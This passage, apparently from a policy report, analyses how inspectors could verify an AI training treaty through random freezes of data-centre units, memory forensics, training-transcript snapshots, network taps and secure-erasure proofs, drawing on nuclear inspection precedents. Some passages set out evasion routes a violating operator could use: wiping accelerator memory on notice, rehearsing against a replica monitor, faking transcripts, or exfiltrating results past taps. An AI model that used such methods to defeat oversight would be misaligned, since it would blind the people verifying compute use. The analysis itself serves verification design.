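4. Inspectors compare the mailbox declarations with the items that should still be there, and measure a sample of them.

The operator has to commit to its records before it learns whether inspectors will come. If it has removed uranium, it must either declare the loss or file a false record that inspectors may check the next day. Without the mailbox, it could wait until inspectors announced a visit and then correct its records.

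The retention period determines how much inspectors can check. If a plant holds every container for five days and inspectors come on six random days a year, any one container has about an 8% chance of being there during a visit. Holding containers for 30 days raises the chance to about 40%, but the operator then needs more storage space and has to deliver its fuel later.

Even a short retention period works well against an operator that cheats continually. If ten of the 100 containers on hand are false, an inspector who measures 20 has a 90.5% chance of finding at least one on the first visit, as with the units inside a data centre. A single false container that leaves after five days would probably escape detection.

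Data centres could use the same sequence. Each day, an operator could send inspectors a commitment to its records of computing jobs, using the hashing method described for the draw. It would then keep the records for an agreed period. Storing records is probably much cheaper than storing uranium, so the period could be months instead of days. The commitment would prevent the operator from rewriting a record after the draw, but it would not prove that the record was true when filed.

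### Unannounced access to centrifuge plants

Centrifuge plants enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas in groups of connected machines called cascades. A plant built to make reactor fuel could make weapons material if the operator changed the connections between the machines or fed the product through them again. Inspectors therefore want to see the cascade halls. But the centrifuge design is a secret that could help another country build a bomb, so operators do not want inspectors to look too closely.

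In the early 1980s, a group of countries with centrifuge technology agreed with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, on a compromise called limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors may ask to enter the cascade halls without advance notice a limited number of times a year, and the operator must admit them within two hours.

Two hours' notice gives a nuclear plant operator time to cover sensitive equipment, but not to rebuild the piping. The acceptable delay therefore depends on how quickly a violator could remove the evidence. A data centre operator can stop a training run and start deleting files within minutes, so two hours would be too long unless a freeze took effect immediately.

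According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or roughly 2.3 per facility. In the reference case, five visits a month come to 0.6 per facility a year, and 20 visits a month come to 2.4. The higher rate, which is needed to detect a ten-month violation with a probability of about 90%, is close to the IAEA's current rate. However, most of the IAEA's activities are not surprise inspections, and none involves freezing a billion dollars' worth of computers.

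### Three inspections or seven

Governments can calculate what an inspection rate would detect, but they still have to decide how many inspections to accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so some tremors would need an inspection on the ground. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

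War on the Rocks argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Every inspection was also an opportunity for espionage. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The negotiations for a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections.

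Statistics could not have settled the dispute. If ten of 100 unexplained tremors in a year were tests, three random inspections would have a 27% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 53% chance. Inspectors would do better if they could pick out the most suspicious tremors. A government could reasonably prefer three inspections if it mainly feared spying, or seven or more if it mainly feared secret tests.

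Parties to an AI treaty might have the same argument over whether to allow five or 20 visits a month. They would know how much the higher number improves detection, but would still have to decide whether this was worth admitting a rival's inspectors another 180 times a year. They might end the argument as the negotiators did in 1963, by exempting whatever is hardest to inspect, such as military data centres.

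### Missiles can be counted, but computations cannot

The missile treaties mostly limited objects. A banned missile is illegal even when nobody is using it, so finding one is enough to prove a violation. A limit on the number of chips is similar, since inspectors can count them. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that data centres could file confidential hardware inventories modelled on the lists of material that nuclear plants send to the IAEA. The inventories would cover chips, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low for now, because it would need a central body with the power to demand the inventories.

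A limit on training differs from a limit on missiles because the violation lies in how someone uses a chip. The same accelerator can do permitted or forbidden work and look the same throughout. Keeping a missile in place preserves the evidence that inspectors need, but an operator can erase a server's memory without moving it. The freeze therefore bans use and alteration as well as movement.

The difference also makes it harder to protect secrets. INF inspectors could ignore any space too small for a missile or other listed item, so the host could keep much of a base closed to them. Inspectors have no equally simple rule for separating the information that would reveal a forbidden training run from everything else on a chip. War on the Rocks places large AI clusters between missile silos, which are easy to see and identify, and biotechnology, where the same equipment can make beer, vaccines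 or weapons. A cluster is a large building that uses a lot of power, but it may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs on the same chips. An inspector trying to measure a training run could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

The article proposes "filterable" monitoring, in which evidence of compliance would be separate from other information and the inspected party could check what inspectors had collected, kept and disclosed. It describes the idea that this could work against a determined state as conjecture. It also warns that a rival could store collected data and analyse them later with better AI, so even after a short visit to a few frozen units, the host would have to consider what inspectors could learn from their records years later.

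Andersson Sundén and colleagues raise two practical problems. An AI inspectorate could struggle to keep qualified staff, because inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI capabilities also change every six to 24 months, whereas the inspection rules for chemical weapons have largely stayed the same since 1997.

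One study, based on a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties, concludes that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with inspections as a backstop. International inspectorates in the database use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by one party to another do. This shows what governments have accepted, but not which method detects more violations. In 95% of the bilateral treaties in the database, the parties inspect each other, and a first agreement between the United States and China would most likely use the same arrangement.

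The fuel plant is probably a better model for a data centre than the missile base. Uranium passes through the plant continuously, much as computing jobs pass through a data centre, and inspectors check the operator's earlier declarations against the material that is still there. Inspectors can weigh a container of uranium and measure its enrichment a month after the operator filled it, but a finished computation leaves only the files, logs and memory contents that the operator has kept, which the operator may have altered.

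## Freezing computing equipment until it is examined

How much evidence a freeze preserves until inspectors arrive depends on what it forbids the operator to do.

### Four kinds of freeze

A freeze can mean any of four things, from a ban on moving equipment to a complete power cut.

| Kind of freeze | What continues | What it preserves | What can still disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| No equipment moves | All computing | The number, identity and location of the chips | Memory, logs, files and settings |
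| No configuration or stored record changes | Jobs that only add new records | Also logs, files, software versions and cabling | Memory |
| Work stops but power stays on | Cooling and basic system software | Also memory, if the operator suspends jobs instead of ending them | Short-lived system data |
| Power is cut | Nothing | Hardware, cabling and disks | Memory, and access to encrypted disks |

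A ban on moving equipment, like those in the missile treaties, is enough to check a limit on the number of chips. It places almost no burden on the operator, but it doesn't preserve evidence of what the chips were doing.

Stored records contain much more of that evidence. The *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists logs of commands and log-ins, scheduled tasks, temporary files and the remains of deleted files in unused disk space. A computer that stays in use may overwrite those remains, even if its operator is honest. Most jobs have to write to disk, so a workable rule would let programs add records but not change or delete any.

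The most direct evidence of a training run is in the accelerators' memory, which contains the model's weights and the corrections that the chips are calculating. NIST calls such data volatile, meaning it vanishes when the computer loses power. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a unit of 100 H100s has 8 terabytes, enough for four copies of the weights of a trillion-weight model at two bytes per weight, although a real run may spread one copy over several units.

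To preserve the data in memory, the operator has to suspend its jobs. If it ends them, the system treats their memory as free, and the next program may overwrite it. Some data may survive for a while. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) showed that images left by programs could be recovered from the memory of graphics processors, the type of chip that includes the H100. Newer systems may clear their memory more thoroughly, so inspectors should not count on recovering data after a job ends.

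Cutting the power is worse for memory, because the cells of a memory chip leak charge and normally have to be refreshed every 32 or 64 milliseconds. They don't lose their data at once, though. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) cites an experiment in which Halderman and colleagues cooled a chip to −50 °C with a can of compressed air, and it kept 99.9% of its data for minutes. Inspectors could hardly do this with thousands of accelerators whose memory sits under heat sinks, and an operator could defeat the method by encrypting the memory.

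A power cut can also make the disks unreadable, because the keys that unlock them may exist only in memory. The operator could then claim to have lost its own copies of the keys. But a computer without power can't delete anything, and inspectors can easily check that it is off.

The order in which inspectors collect evidence therefore matters. The SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity specialists, ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears, starting with the processor's registers and cache and ending with disks, remote logs and archives. Inspectors could follow this order by having the operator suspend the work and then examining memory before cutting the power.

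Whether to unplug network cables is a harder choice. NIST warns that even unplugging a computer from its network can destroy important information, such as the list of its current connections. In a training run, that list could reveal which other racks took part. But leaving the cables connected would let someone outside the room send a command to delete files. A reasonable compromise is for the operator to record the connections and then immediately disconnect the unit.

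Inspectors also can't fully trust the computer they are examining. According to NIST, an intruder may have installed hidden software that returns false information or deletes files, and even examiners who bring their own tools aren't guaranteed accurate results. In a treaty inspection, the machine's owner may have installed such software. Copying a running computer's memory also changes part of it, so the two sides should agree beforehand on the copying tool and the changes it normally causes.

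### A freeze hour by hour

The following timetable shows a freeze at facility 22, which was selected using the two governments' numbers in the earlier example. The deadlines are invented.

1. **Notice (hour 0).** The inspecting government reveals its number to the host government and the facility's duty office at the same time.
2. **Confirmation (within 10 minutes).** The operator acknowledges the message, halts all deletions and configuration changes, and sends hashes of its job list and equipment inventory.
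3. **Stopping work (within 1 hour).** The operator saves a last copy of each job inside the building and suspends the job. It switches users to copies of the same service that are already running elsewhere.
4. **Sealing (within 3 hours).** Staff record and disconnect the cables, close the racks and attach numbered seals in front of a live camera.
5. **Monitoring (until hour 24).** Cameras, power meters and guards at the exits watch the building until inspectors arrive.
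6. **Examination (hours 24 to 48).** A second draw selects 20 of the 100 units. The other 80 return to work while inspectors examine the 20.
7. **Release (by hour 48).** Both sides sign for each unit, inspectors remove its seals and the operator restarts it.

Neither government can start a random freeze whenever it likes. If the draw selected facility 22 but the message named facility 23, the operator could repeat the calculation and expose the mistake or abuse. For a challenge inspection, the treaty's governing council would make the decision instead of a draw. In either case, the host country needs a law requiring operators to comply, because a foreign inspectorate has no authority of its own over a private company.

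Moving permitted work is risky because a violator could move forbidden work along with it. So the operator in the timetable may switch users to copies that were already running elsewhere before the notice, but may not send any new data out of the building. The last saved copy of a training job must also stay inside. Inspectors receive its hash so that the operator can't later replace it with a harmless file.

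Before they arrive, inspectors can partly confirm remotely that work has stopped. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them use up to 7 megawatts, and their consumption should fall sharply within the first hour of a freeze. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It already lists measurements of power, heat and network traffic among its monitoring methods. To show that video of the racks is live, staff could hold up a code that the inspecting government sent a minute earlier.

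None of these checks reveals whether the operator wiped the memory before stopping. An H100 can overwrite all 80 gigabytes of its memory in about a fortieth of a second, because it can write more than three terabytes a second. A violator could prepare a program that does this as soon as the notice arrives, and any procedure that depends on the operator's staff would be too slow to prevent it.

A violator can't escape just by wiping the memory, though. If the job list for a unit includes a chatbot, the chatbot's weights should be in that unit's memory, and the treaty can treat unexplained blank memory as a failure to preserve evidence. The violator would have to replace the forbidden model with a plausible permitted one that also matched the records it had committed to on earlier days. That is hard to improvise, but a government could rehearse it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust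 AI compute verification* notes that an attacker can secretly test its methods on a replica of the monitoring system and use only the ones that work reliably.

Seals only show that someone has opened a rack or reconnected a cable. They don't block a command that arrives through a cable or wireless device that staff overlooked. The system overview predicts that seals won't give full assurance against a highly capable state in the near future, and may never do so. Its design also relies on cameras, sensors and guards from diverse backgrounds. Sensors could detect suspicious radio or acoustic signals from the servers and send the inspecting side only an alarm. A short freeze depends less on the quality of its seals because watching a building closely is much easier for two days than for years.

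### Stopping chips from a distance

A remote stop command could suspend the chips before the operator learned of the freeze, leaving a violator no time to wipe the memory. Plan A's remote stop for AI chips would work this way, and Astral Codex Ten suggests cruder kill switches until the technology is ready. A crude switch that cut the power would erase the memory, so it could enforce a shutdown but not preserve evidence.

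Stop commands can fail on a much larger scale than physical seals. Someone has to attach a seal to each rack, in view of the other side, and a seal that breaks by accident causes a dispute about one rack. A faulty or malicious stop command could shut down a million accelerators in seconds. Even a government with nothing to hide may refuse to give its rival that power, because the rival could use it in a crisis.

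The keys that authorise a command would also have to be protected. Scher and Thiergart consider key protection the main security problem for chips that report their own location, because anyone who extracts a chip's private key can fake the report. With a stop command, an outsider who stole a government's key could halt the chips, and an operator who extracted a chip's key could fake a report that the chip had stopped while it kept working. The designers would also have to decide whether a chip should stop when it loses contact. If it stops, cutting one cable could disable a data centre. If it keeps running, a violator could evade the stop command by cutting the cable.

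The parties could limit the danger by making the freeze command work only at facilities selected in the random draw. A device at each facility would store both governments' commitments and suspend the accelerators only if it received two numbers that matched those commitments and selected that facility. Neither government could then stop more than the five facilities drawn that month, or choose which ones. The freeze would expire after 48 hours unless both governments extended it. Both would still have to trust the device, and a flaw in its design could affect all 100 facilities.

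A secure processor attached to each accelerator might make long freezes unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart describe processors that could save snapshots of a chip's memory and control which other chips it communicates with. The accelerator could resume work once its snapshot was complete, and inspectors could examine the copy later. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready within two years and fitted to existing chips. Harack and colleagues, considering a related use of such technology, rate agreements on detecting and responding to computational emergencies as impossible to verify today and "maybe" verifiable after five years of serious effort. An agreement that began soon would therefore have to rely on operators, seals and guards.

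### What the lost time costs

The million accelerators in the reference case provide 720 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month. Freezing five whole facilities for 48 hours removes

5 × 10,000 × 48 = 2.4 million accelerator-hours

or 0.33% of the total. If inspectors could freeze only 20% of the units from the beginning, the loss would be 480,000 accelerator-hours, or 0.067%. The timetable above falls in between, because the whole facility stops for the first day and only a fifth of it for the second.

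Rental prices give a rough value for this time. The cloud company Nebius was due to raise its on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, which relied on a customer notice that users had shared online. The average price was lower, at nearly $3 in August, according to Silicon Data figures reported in World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (in Chinese). Long contracts can be cheaper still. In October a provider in eastern China offered H100s for five years at 14.58 yuan (roughly $2) an hour but had not yet closed the deal, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*.

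| Monthly freeze | Accelerator-hours lost | Share of total | Cost at $3 an hour | Cost at $4.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of units in five facilities, 48 hours | 480,000 | 0.067% | $1.4 million | $2.2 million |
| Five whole facilities for 24 hours, then 20% of units for 24 hours | 1,440,000 | 0.20% | $4.3 million | $6.5 million |
| Five whole facilities, 48 hours | 2,400,000 | 0.33% | $7.2 million | $10.8 million |
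| Twenty whole facilities, 48 hours | 9,600,000 | 1.33% | $28.8 million | $43.2 million |

At the higher price, freezing one whole facility for 48 hours costs $2.16 million, about 700 times the $3,000 that IAPS estimates for an inspection that only looks for missing chips. If inspectors arrived after six hours instead of 24 and then kept 20% of the units frozen for the remaining 42 hours, the five inspections would cost $3.2 million a month instead of $6.5 million.

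These figures are still small compared with the value of the hardware's output. The system overview assumes that governments and companies will accept monitoring equipment that costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Lost computing time is not quite the same as equipment cost, but five inspections a month would be well below 1%, and 20 would be slightly above it.

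Rental prices probably overstate the loss when some accelerators would have been idle anyway, and also because suspended accelerators use less electricity. Rental prices understate the loss when a two-day delay makes a company miss a deadline or lose a customer.

### One unit can halt a much larger job

The table assumes that the accelerators outside the freeze keep working, but they may be unable to. In a synchronised training run, each group of accelerators waits until all the groups have exchanged their corrections before starting the next step. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the capacity of the high-speed cables between racks at about 400 gigabytes a second. Running a finished model needs much less communication, because the machines mainly exchange text.

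If one unit in such a run stops, the others must wait for its corrections. Freezing 100 accelerators for 48 hours directly costs $21,600, at $4.50 an hour each. If they belong to a run that fills the facility, all 10,000 accelerators stop and the cost is $2.16 million. If the run extends over ten linked facilities, the cost is $21.6 million. In the worst case, the five facilities drawn in a month belong to five separate runs of that size. Half the country's accelerators would then stop for two days, at a cost of $108 million, or 3.3% of the country's computing time that month.

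Developers can avoid most of this loss by restarting from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the other numbers that the run needs to continue. If a run saves a checkpoint every hour, an unexpected stop wastes half an hour of work on average. For 10,000 accelerators, that is 5,000 accelerator-hours, or $22,500. If the operator is allowed to save one more checkpoint after the notice, it loses almost nothing. A checkpoint for a trillion-weight model might take up 14 terabytes, which could be saved in less than three minutes at 100 gigabytes a second.

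A checkpoint saves past work, but the run needs other hardware to continue. If inspectors froze one unit and the facility had a spare, the operator could resume within minutes. If they froze 20 of 100 units, the operator could restart the run on the remaining 80 at about 80% of the previous speed, but might have to regroup the hardware first. For example, if each copy of the model occupied four units, freezing 20 units at random would leave only about ten of the 25 groups intact, but the 80 available units could form 20 new groups.

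Buying spare hardware just for inspections would rarely make sense. Five idle units would cost a facility $19.7 million a year at the rental price, whereas it can expect to lose about $1.3 million a year to whole-facility freezes at five draws a month. But operators may already keep spares to replace broken equipment, or could use spares for work they can interrupt at any time.

If runs may continue on other hardware during a freeze, a violator could restart a forbidden run on equipment that inspectors had not selected. The freeze would then preserve evidence without stopping the violation. The treaty could let declared runs continue elsewhere if inspectors already have their checkpoint hashes, and require undeclared runs to wait until the examination ends.

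### Hospitals, armed forces and cloud customers

Some users can't wait 48 hours for a freeze to end. A hospital may depend on a model in the selected facility to read scans, or an emergency service may use one to send ambulances. An exemption for any facility that does medical work would be too broad, because one cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons (Uppsala University, 2026). The same source contrasts AI chips with sarin, a nerve agent that has no civilian use.

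A better solution is to switch critical services to another facility during a freeze. The operator would register each service in advance, keep a copy running at the other facility and test the switch regularly. Hospitals need this protection against fires and power failures anyway. The arrangement would weaken verification only slightly, because the standby copy of a finished model uses few accelerators and its hash is already on record. Both facilities could be selected for a freeze in the same month, so the operator would need either a third location or permission to delay one freeze.

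Where no substitute exists, the parties could exempt a few units, but two exempt units at each of the 100 facilities would total 20,000 accelerators. A violator who could link them perfectly would complete the forbidden run in about 145 days without any risk of a freeze. Inspectors could make this much harder by replacing the fast cables to the exempt units with ordinary connections of about 100 megabytes a second, as *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests for slowing training in general. An exchange of corrections that took one second at 400 gigabytes a second would then take more than an hour, while a model that reads scans could probably continue to work. Inspectors would lose the contents of the exempt units' memory, because the hospital's work would keep overwriting them.

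Military work is harder because a government may find both the freeze and the examination unacceptable. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. If a facility runs both a missile warning system and commercial AI training, its host has a legitimate reason to resist every freeze, and housing the warning system separately would remove that reason.

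Some of these separate military sites would still need an exemption. In the reference case, a single exempt facility of normal size could complete the forbidden run, so exemptions should depend on size. A site with 1,000 accelerators would need about eight years to complete the run, so inspectors could tolerate a few isolated sites of that size but not many linked ones. For larger sites, the host could have the right to postpone a freeze for a few days, perhaps once a year. The host could remove evidence during the delay, so the inspecting government might be allowed to freeze a second facility of its choice in return. That would discourage frivolous delays, but it would not recover what the host had deleted.

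Cloud customers may lose two days of work because of another customer's behaviour or because their building was drawn at random. The provider could offer cheaper contracts to customers who accept interruptions and put the others in facilities with a substitute nearby. It can't warn customers before the freeze, since any of them might be the violator. It also can't let them copy their files out of the building after the notice, so they would have to restart from copies they had already stored elsewhere.

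A frozen unit may contain data from customers who have already left. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* reviews an earlier analysis of graphics processors in cloud systems, which found several ways data could leak. Providers could clear the memory between customers, but this would also erase traces of earlier training. The treaty could allow clearing only on a fixed schedule and require a record each time, so that inspectors could tell it apart from an attempt to destroy evidence.

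### Repeated freezes and compensation

A government might try to damage a rival's company by repeatedly freezing its equipment. The random draw makes this difficult because neither side controls the result. Challenge inspections are easier to use for harassment because a government chooses the target.

Inspectors could abuse the length of a freeze more easily than the selection. If they kept all five facilities frozen for two weeks each month instead of 48 hours, the country would lose 2.3% of its computing time instead of 0.33%. At $4.50 an hour, the larger loss would be $75.6 million. The treaty could limit whole-facility freezes to 24 hours after notice and the examination of selected units to another 24 hours. Inspectors who needed longer would have to name the unit and file a specific objection. Keeping one unit for two weeks would cost about $151,000, plus any losses from a larger job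 that depended on it.

Strict time limits help a violator that can stall. Under a 24-hour limit, a host that held inspectors at the gate for 20 hours would leave them only four hours to examine the equipment, so delays that the host causes should not count toward the limit. Even then, a fixed limit rules out slow tests and lets a violator estimate how much examination its concealment has to withstand.

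Compensation would make freezes more acceptable without weakening the evidence. If the parties paid $4.50 for every accelerator-hour lost, five whole-facility freezes a month would cost them about $130 million a year, or $130 for each of the million accelerators. With a flat rate, companies could claim compensation without revealing what a job was worth. But the rate should follow the market. By late October 2026, H100 rents had risen 35% since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which cites an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

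If the inspecting government paid operators for each freeze, it would have a reason to skip some draws or release units early. A common fund that both governments pay into in advance avoids this. Payment could wait until the units pass their examination, so that a violator isn't paid for equipment used in a forbidden run. The payment should probably be slightly below the market rental price. Otherwise, an operator with idle accelerators could profit from a freeze and would have no reason to help inspectors finish quickly.

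## What examining a frozen unit can show

Inspectors examining a frozen unit want to know whether its chips are the declared ones, what the chips were doing when they stopped, and what they did in the months before. The last question is the hardest and usually the most important, because on any given day most of the computation in a forbidden training run has already been done.

| Question | Evidence | Main weakness |
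|---|---|---|
| Are the declared chips present? | Serial numbers, seals, performance tests, cabling | No information about use |
| What were they doing at the freeze? | Memory contents, job list, open connections | The operator may have wiped or replaced the contents |
| What did they do earlier? | Logs, saved snapshots, network records, recomputation | Depends on records that the operator could not rewrite |

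### Chips, cables and memory

Shavit notes that manufacturers often burn a serial number into a chip, and that inspectors can read it both through software and on the hardware. If the number matches the declaration, the operator still has that chip and has not secretly sold it. Since a fake server can carry a genuine-looking label, inspectors should also give the chip a calculation whose answer they know and time how long it takes. They should copy the memory first, because the test would overwrite part of it.

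Cabling indicates which units could have worked together. If an operator declares that ten units each serve a separate chatbot, but fast cables join all ten, the units could have been training one model together. This proves little by itself, because many operators wire every unit the same way so they can switch between tasks. A unit with only an ordinary connection could hardly have taken part in a large synchronised run, unless someone removed a faster cable before staff attached the seals, which only rule out later changes.

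If the operator suspended its jobs properly, inspectors can compare the unit's memory with the job list. For example, if the unit is listed as serving a registered chatbot, inspectors hash the weights in memory and check the result against the registered hash. A match shows that the chatbot was loaded when the unit was frozen, though the unit could have been training something else the day before.

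Training also leaves more in memory than serving does. For each weight, a typical training program stores a correction and two running averages of earlier corrections, which it uses to calculate how far to adjust the weight. A trillion-weight model takes up about 2 terabytes when serving users, while the checkpoint in the earlier example took up 14. Finding corrections and averages in memory therefore suggests that the unit was training a model, while weights stored alongside users' conversations suggest serving.

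However, a unit's 8 terabytes of memory would hold only a fragment of that training run. Shavit calls such a fragment a weight shard. A shard on its own is of no use to inspectors, because they don't know the other shards or how many there are. They also can't use it to determine how much computation went into the model, since a model has the same number of weights after one day of training as after 200. To check a limit on total FLOP, they need a history of the run.

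Ordinary logs contain some of that history, but the operator writes them, and they could be false even if the operator commits to them every day. Inspectors need to test the operator's account against something the chips did.

### Shavit's snapshots and training transcripts

Shavit's proposal uses the weights themselves for this test. The weights at any point in a run are the almost unique result of the starting values, the settings and the training data in their exact order. An operator that has to explain a particular set of weights would find it difficult to invent a false history that produces them. The procedure has seven steps:

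1. At random moments, firmware (the basic software built into a chip) briefly stops the chip and copies its weight shard to the operator's storage. If the times were predictable, the operator could swap in fake weights just beforehand.
2. The firmware hashes the shard. It keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
3. For every run, the operator keeps a training transcript, consisting of the settings, the data in order and a series of checkpoints. It gives inspectors only hashes of the transcript.
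4. Inspectors select a chip, check its serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. For each hash, the operator has to produce the matching shard and the transcript that explains it.
6. The two sides rerun a few segments of the transcript on a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both trust and that has no connection to the outside world. Starting from one checkpoint, they train on the recorded data and compare the result with the next checkpoint.
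7. If the transcript holds up, programs on the same cluster check it against the treaty, for example by adding up the FLOP or testing the finished model's abilities.

The comparison in step 6 allows for small differences. If W is the recorded checkpoint and W′ the recomputed one, inspectors accept the segment when

‖W − W′‖ < ε

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is a small tolerance that depends on the hardware's random variation and the length of the segment.

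Rerunning all of the training would take as much computation as the original run, and rerunning even a sample takes time. Suppose an operator saves 10,000 checkpoints during a run of 10^26 FLOP, so that each segment between checkpoints takes 10^22 FLOP. A trusted cluster of 100 H100s would need about three days to rerun one segment, and the checkpoints would fill 140,000 terabytes at 14 terabytes each. With ten times as many checkpoints, a segment would take seven hours to rerun, but the operator would need ten times the storage. Inspectors could not finish much of this work during a 48-hour freeze, but once they have the hashes and the relevant shards, they can continue after the unit returns to service.

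A violator could report one long run as many short ones, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. Shavit suggests requiring every run to start from random weights that a known program generates from a short seed, so that inspectors can reproduce them. An operator could also commit to its settings and data before training begins. At that point it doesn't know which weights the firmware will record, so it can't tailor a false transcript to them.

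These methods are unproven. Shavit builds on Proof-of-Learning, an earlier technique that lets a developer show it trained a model, and other researchers have found ways to fool the original version. Verifying a treaty is harder still, because a violator knows the true history of its run and may be willing to use more computation to fake a transcript than it used for the training itself. Inspectors have one advantage, since the operator must commit to a transcript without knowing every test they will apply.

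The scheme also requires the right firmware. When Shavit wrote in 2023, owners already had hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. A skilled operator with unlimited physical access can also defeat the firmware. Shavit expects most such attacks to leave physical damage that inspectors could find, which is one reason to combine snapshots with visits.

### Recomputing a sample of network records

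*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* takes the evidence from the cables instead of the chips. This avoids having to trust the chips' firmware, and technicians could add the equipment to existing data centres. A request to a chatbot would leave a record in the following way:

1. The request enters a group of servers through a cable, and the answer leaves by the same route. A tap on the cable copies the traffic and hashes it in small portions. The tap has no changeable software, which makes it harder to hack.
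2. The hashes travel to the inspecting side over an optical fibre. A splitter sends the same light to the operator, which recalculates the hashes to make sure that nothing else is leaving.
3. The operator stores the original traffic. It also writes a manifest, a list of what each stretch of hashes contains.
4. Weeks or months later, inspectors pick some hashes at random. The operator feeds the original data into isolated computers inside its own building.
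5. These computers check the data against the hashes, repeat the claimed calculation and compare the answers.
6. The operator, the inspecting side and a third party each have a computer that they trust. All three computers must agree before any result leaves the room.

Both sides might distrust the powerful chips that repeat the calculation, so the design gives those chips the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed answer. A tampered chip could not produce a matching answer without doing the calculation. A much simpler device, which its owner can check thoroughly, compares the two answers.

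The design suits serving models better than training them, because a group of a few hundred accelerators can serve a model on its own, and little more than text has to cross the group's boundary. For a large training run, inspectors would have to either treat the whole cluster as one group or tap the fast internal cables that carry the corrections and sample their enormous traffic. The system overview leaves open whether such taps would work at realistic cost and scale.

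Taps also miss any work whose results stay inside the group. Inspectors can look for such work by comparing the recorded jobs with what the hardware could have done. If the recorded jobs would use only 60% of a unit's capacity, the operator has to account for the rest. A gap doesn't prove cheating, because accelerators that serve users often wait for requests or for data from memory. A violator might also send results past the tap by radio or through the power lines, so the design needs shielding and sensors.

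Network records let inspectors check past activity while the accelerators keep working. In October, inspectors can sample records from March if the operator had taps in March and still has the data. Every facility therefore needs taps before a violation begins. A freeze, by contrast, can start as soon as the parties have agreed on the rules and trained the inspectors, but it captures only one moment, plus whatever data the operator has kept or failed to delete.

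Inspectors would be harder to deceive with both freezes and network taps than with either alone, because a frozen unit's memory should match the last entries in its manifest. A treaty could begin with freezes and reduce their number as operators installed taps, but parts of the tap design still need to be built, including a fixed-circuit device that removes hidden messages from network traffic at full speed.

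### What the memory-wiping test measured

Inspectors may also want to know that a machine's memory contains nothing hidden. Amodo Design, an engineering firm working on AI verification, has tested a method called proof of secure erasure. Inspectors have the operator fill the memory with random-looking numbers, then ask for the contents of randomly chosen locations. An operator that has secretly kept other data has no room for all the numbers, so it will fail some requests.

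Sending the numbers over a network would be slow. At 400 gigabits a second, filling the 500 terabytes in a rack would take two to three hours. Amodo Design's program instead generates them on the machine from a short seed. Each number, or label, depends on earlier ones:

L(n) = H(n ∥ L(p₁) ∥ … ∥ L(pₖ))

H is a hash function, p₁ to pₖ are the earlier positions that label n depends on, and ∥ means joining the strings. To recreate a missing label, a cheater first has to recreate the labels before it.

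The method works only if recreating a label takes longer than the time allowed for an answer. The test processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes within a one-millisecond limit, so Amodo Design used labels that need at least 65,536 hashes to recreate. An early version of the method would have needed more than 60 hours to fill 130 gibibytes of memory, because it had to calculate about 2,000 times as many labels as it kept. Splitting the memory into sections that the processor could fill in parallel made the filling much faster.

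Nobody has yet wiped a whole rack this way. The firm ran the complete procedure on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, overwriting more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory as well as an attached drive. It then measured speeds on server hardware with Nvidia H200 accelerators and scaled the results up to the larger GB200 system. On that basis, samdorey estimates in *Memory Wipes* that wiping one GB200 compute tray, a single server within the rack, would take 43 minutes, excluding its disks. These are corrected figures, because the original post left out part of the security requirement.

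Disks are much slower. A one-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged 160 mebibytes a second over a full write, which took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, wiping 15 terabytes could take longer than the 24 hours that the earlier timetable allows for an examination, although writing to several drives at once might shorten this.

A successful wipe proves that the memory is empty afterwards, but it can't show what the machine computed before. It would also destroy the best evidence on a frozen unit, so inspectors would have to copy the memory first. A wipe would be more useful just before release, to prevent an undeclared run from resuming with data hidden on the unit. A violator with a checkpoint in another building could still resume the run there.

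### What FlashProve can prove

Cryptography may allow an operator to prove what a model did without letting inspectors see the model. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. On 2 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype for proving that a particular language model produced a particular reply. The operator publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, then generates a proof for each reply. Anyone with the commitment, the question and the reply can check the proof on an ordinary processor.

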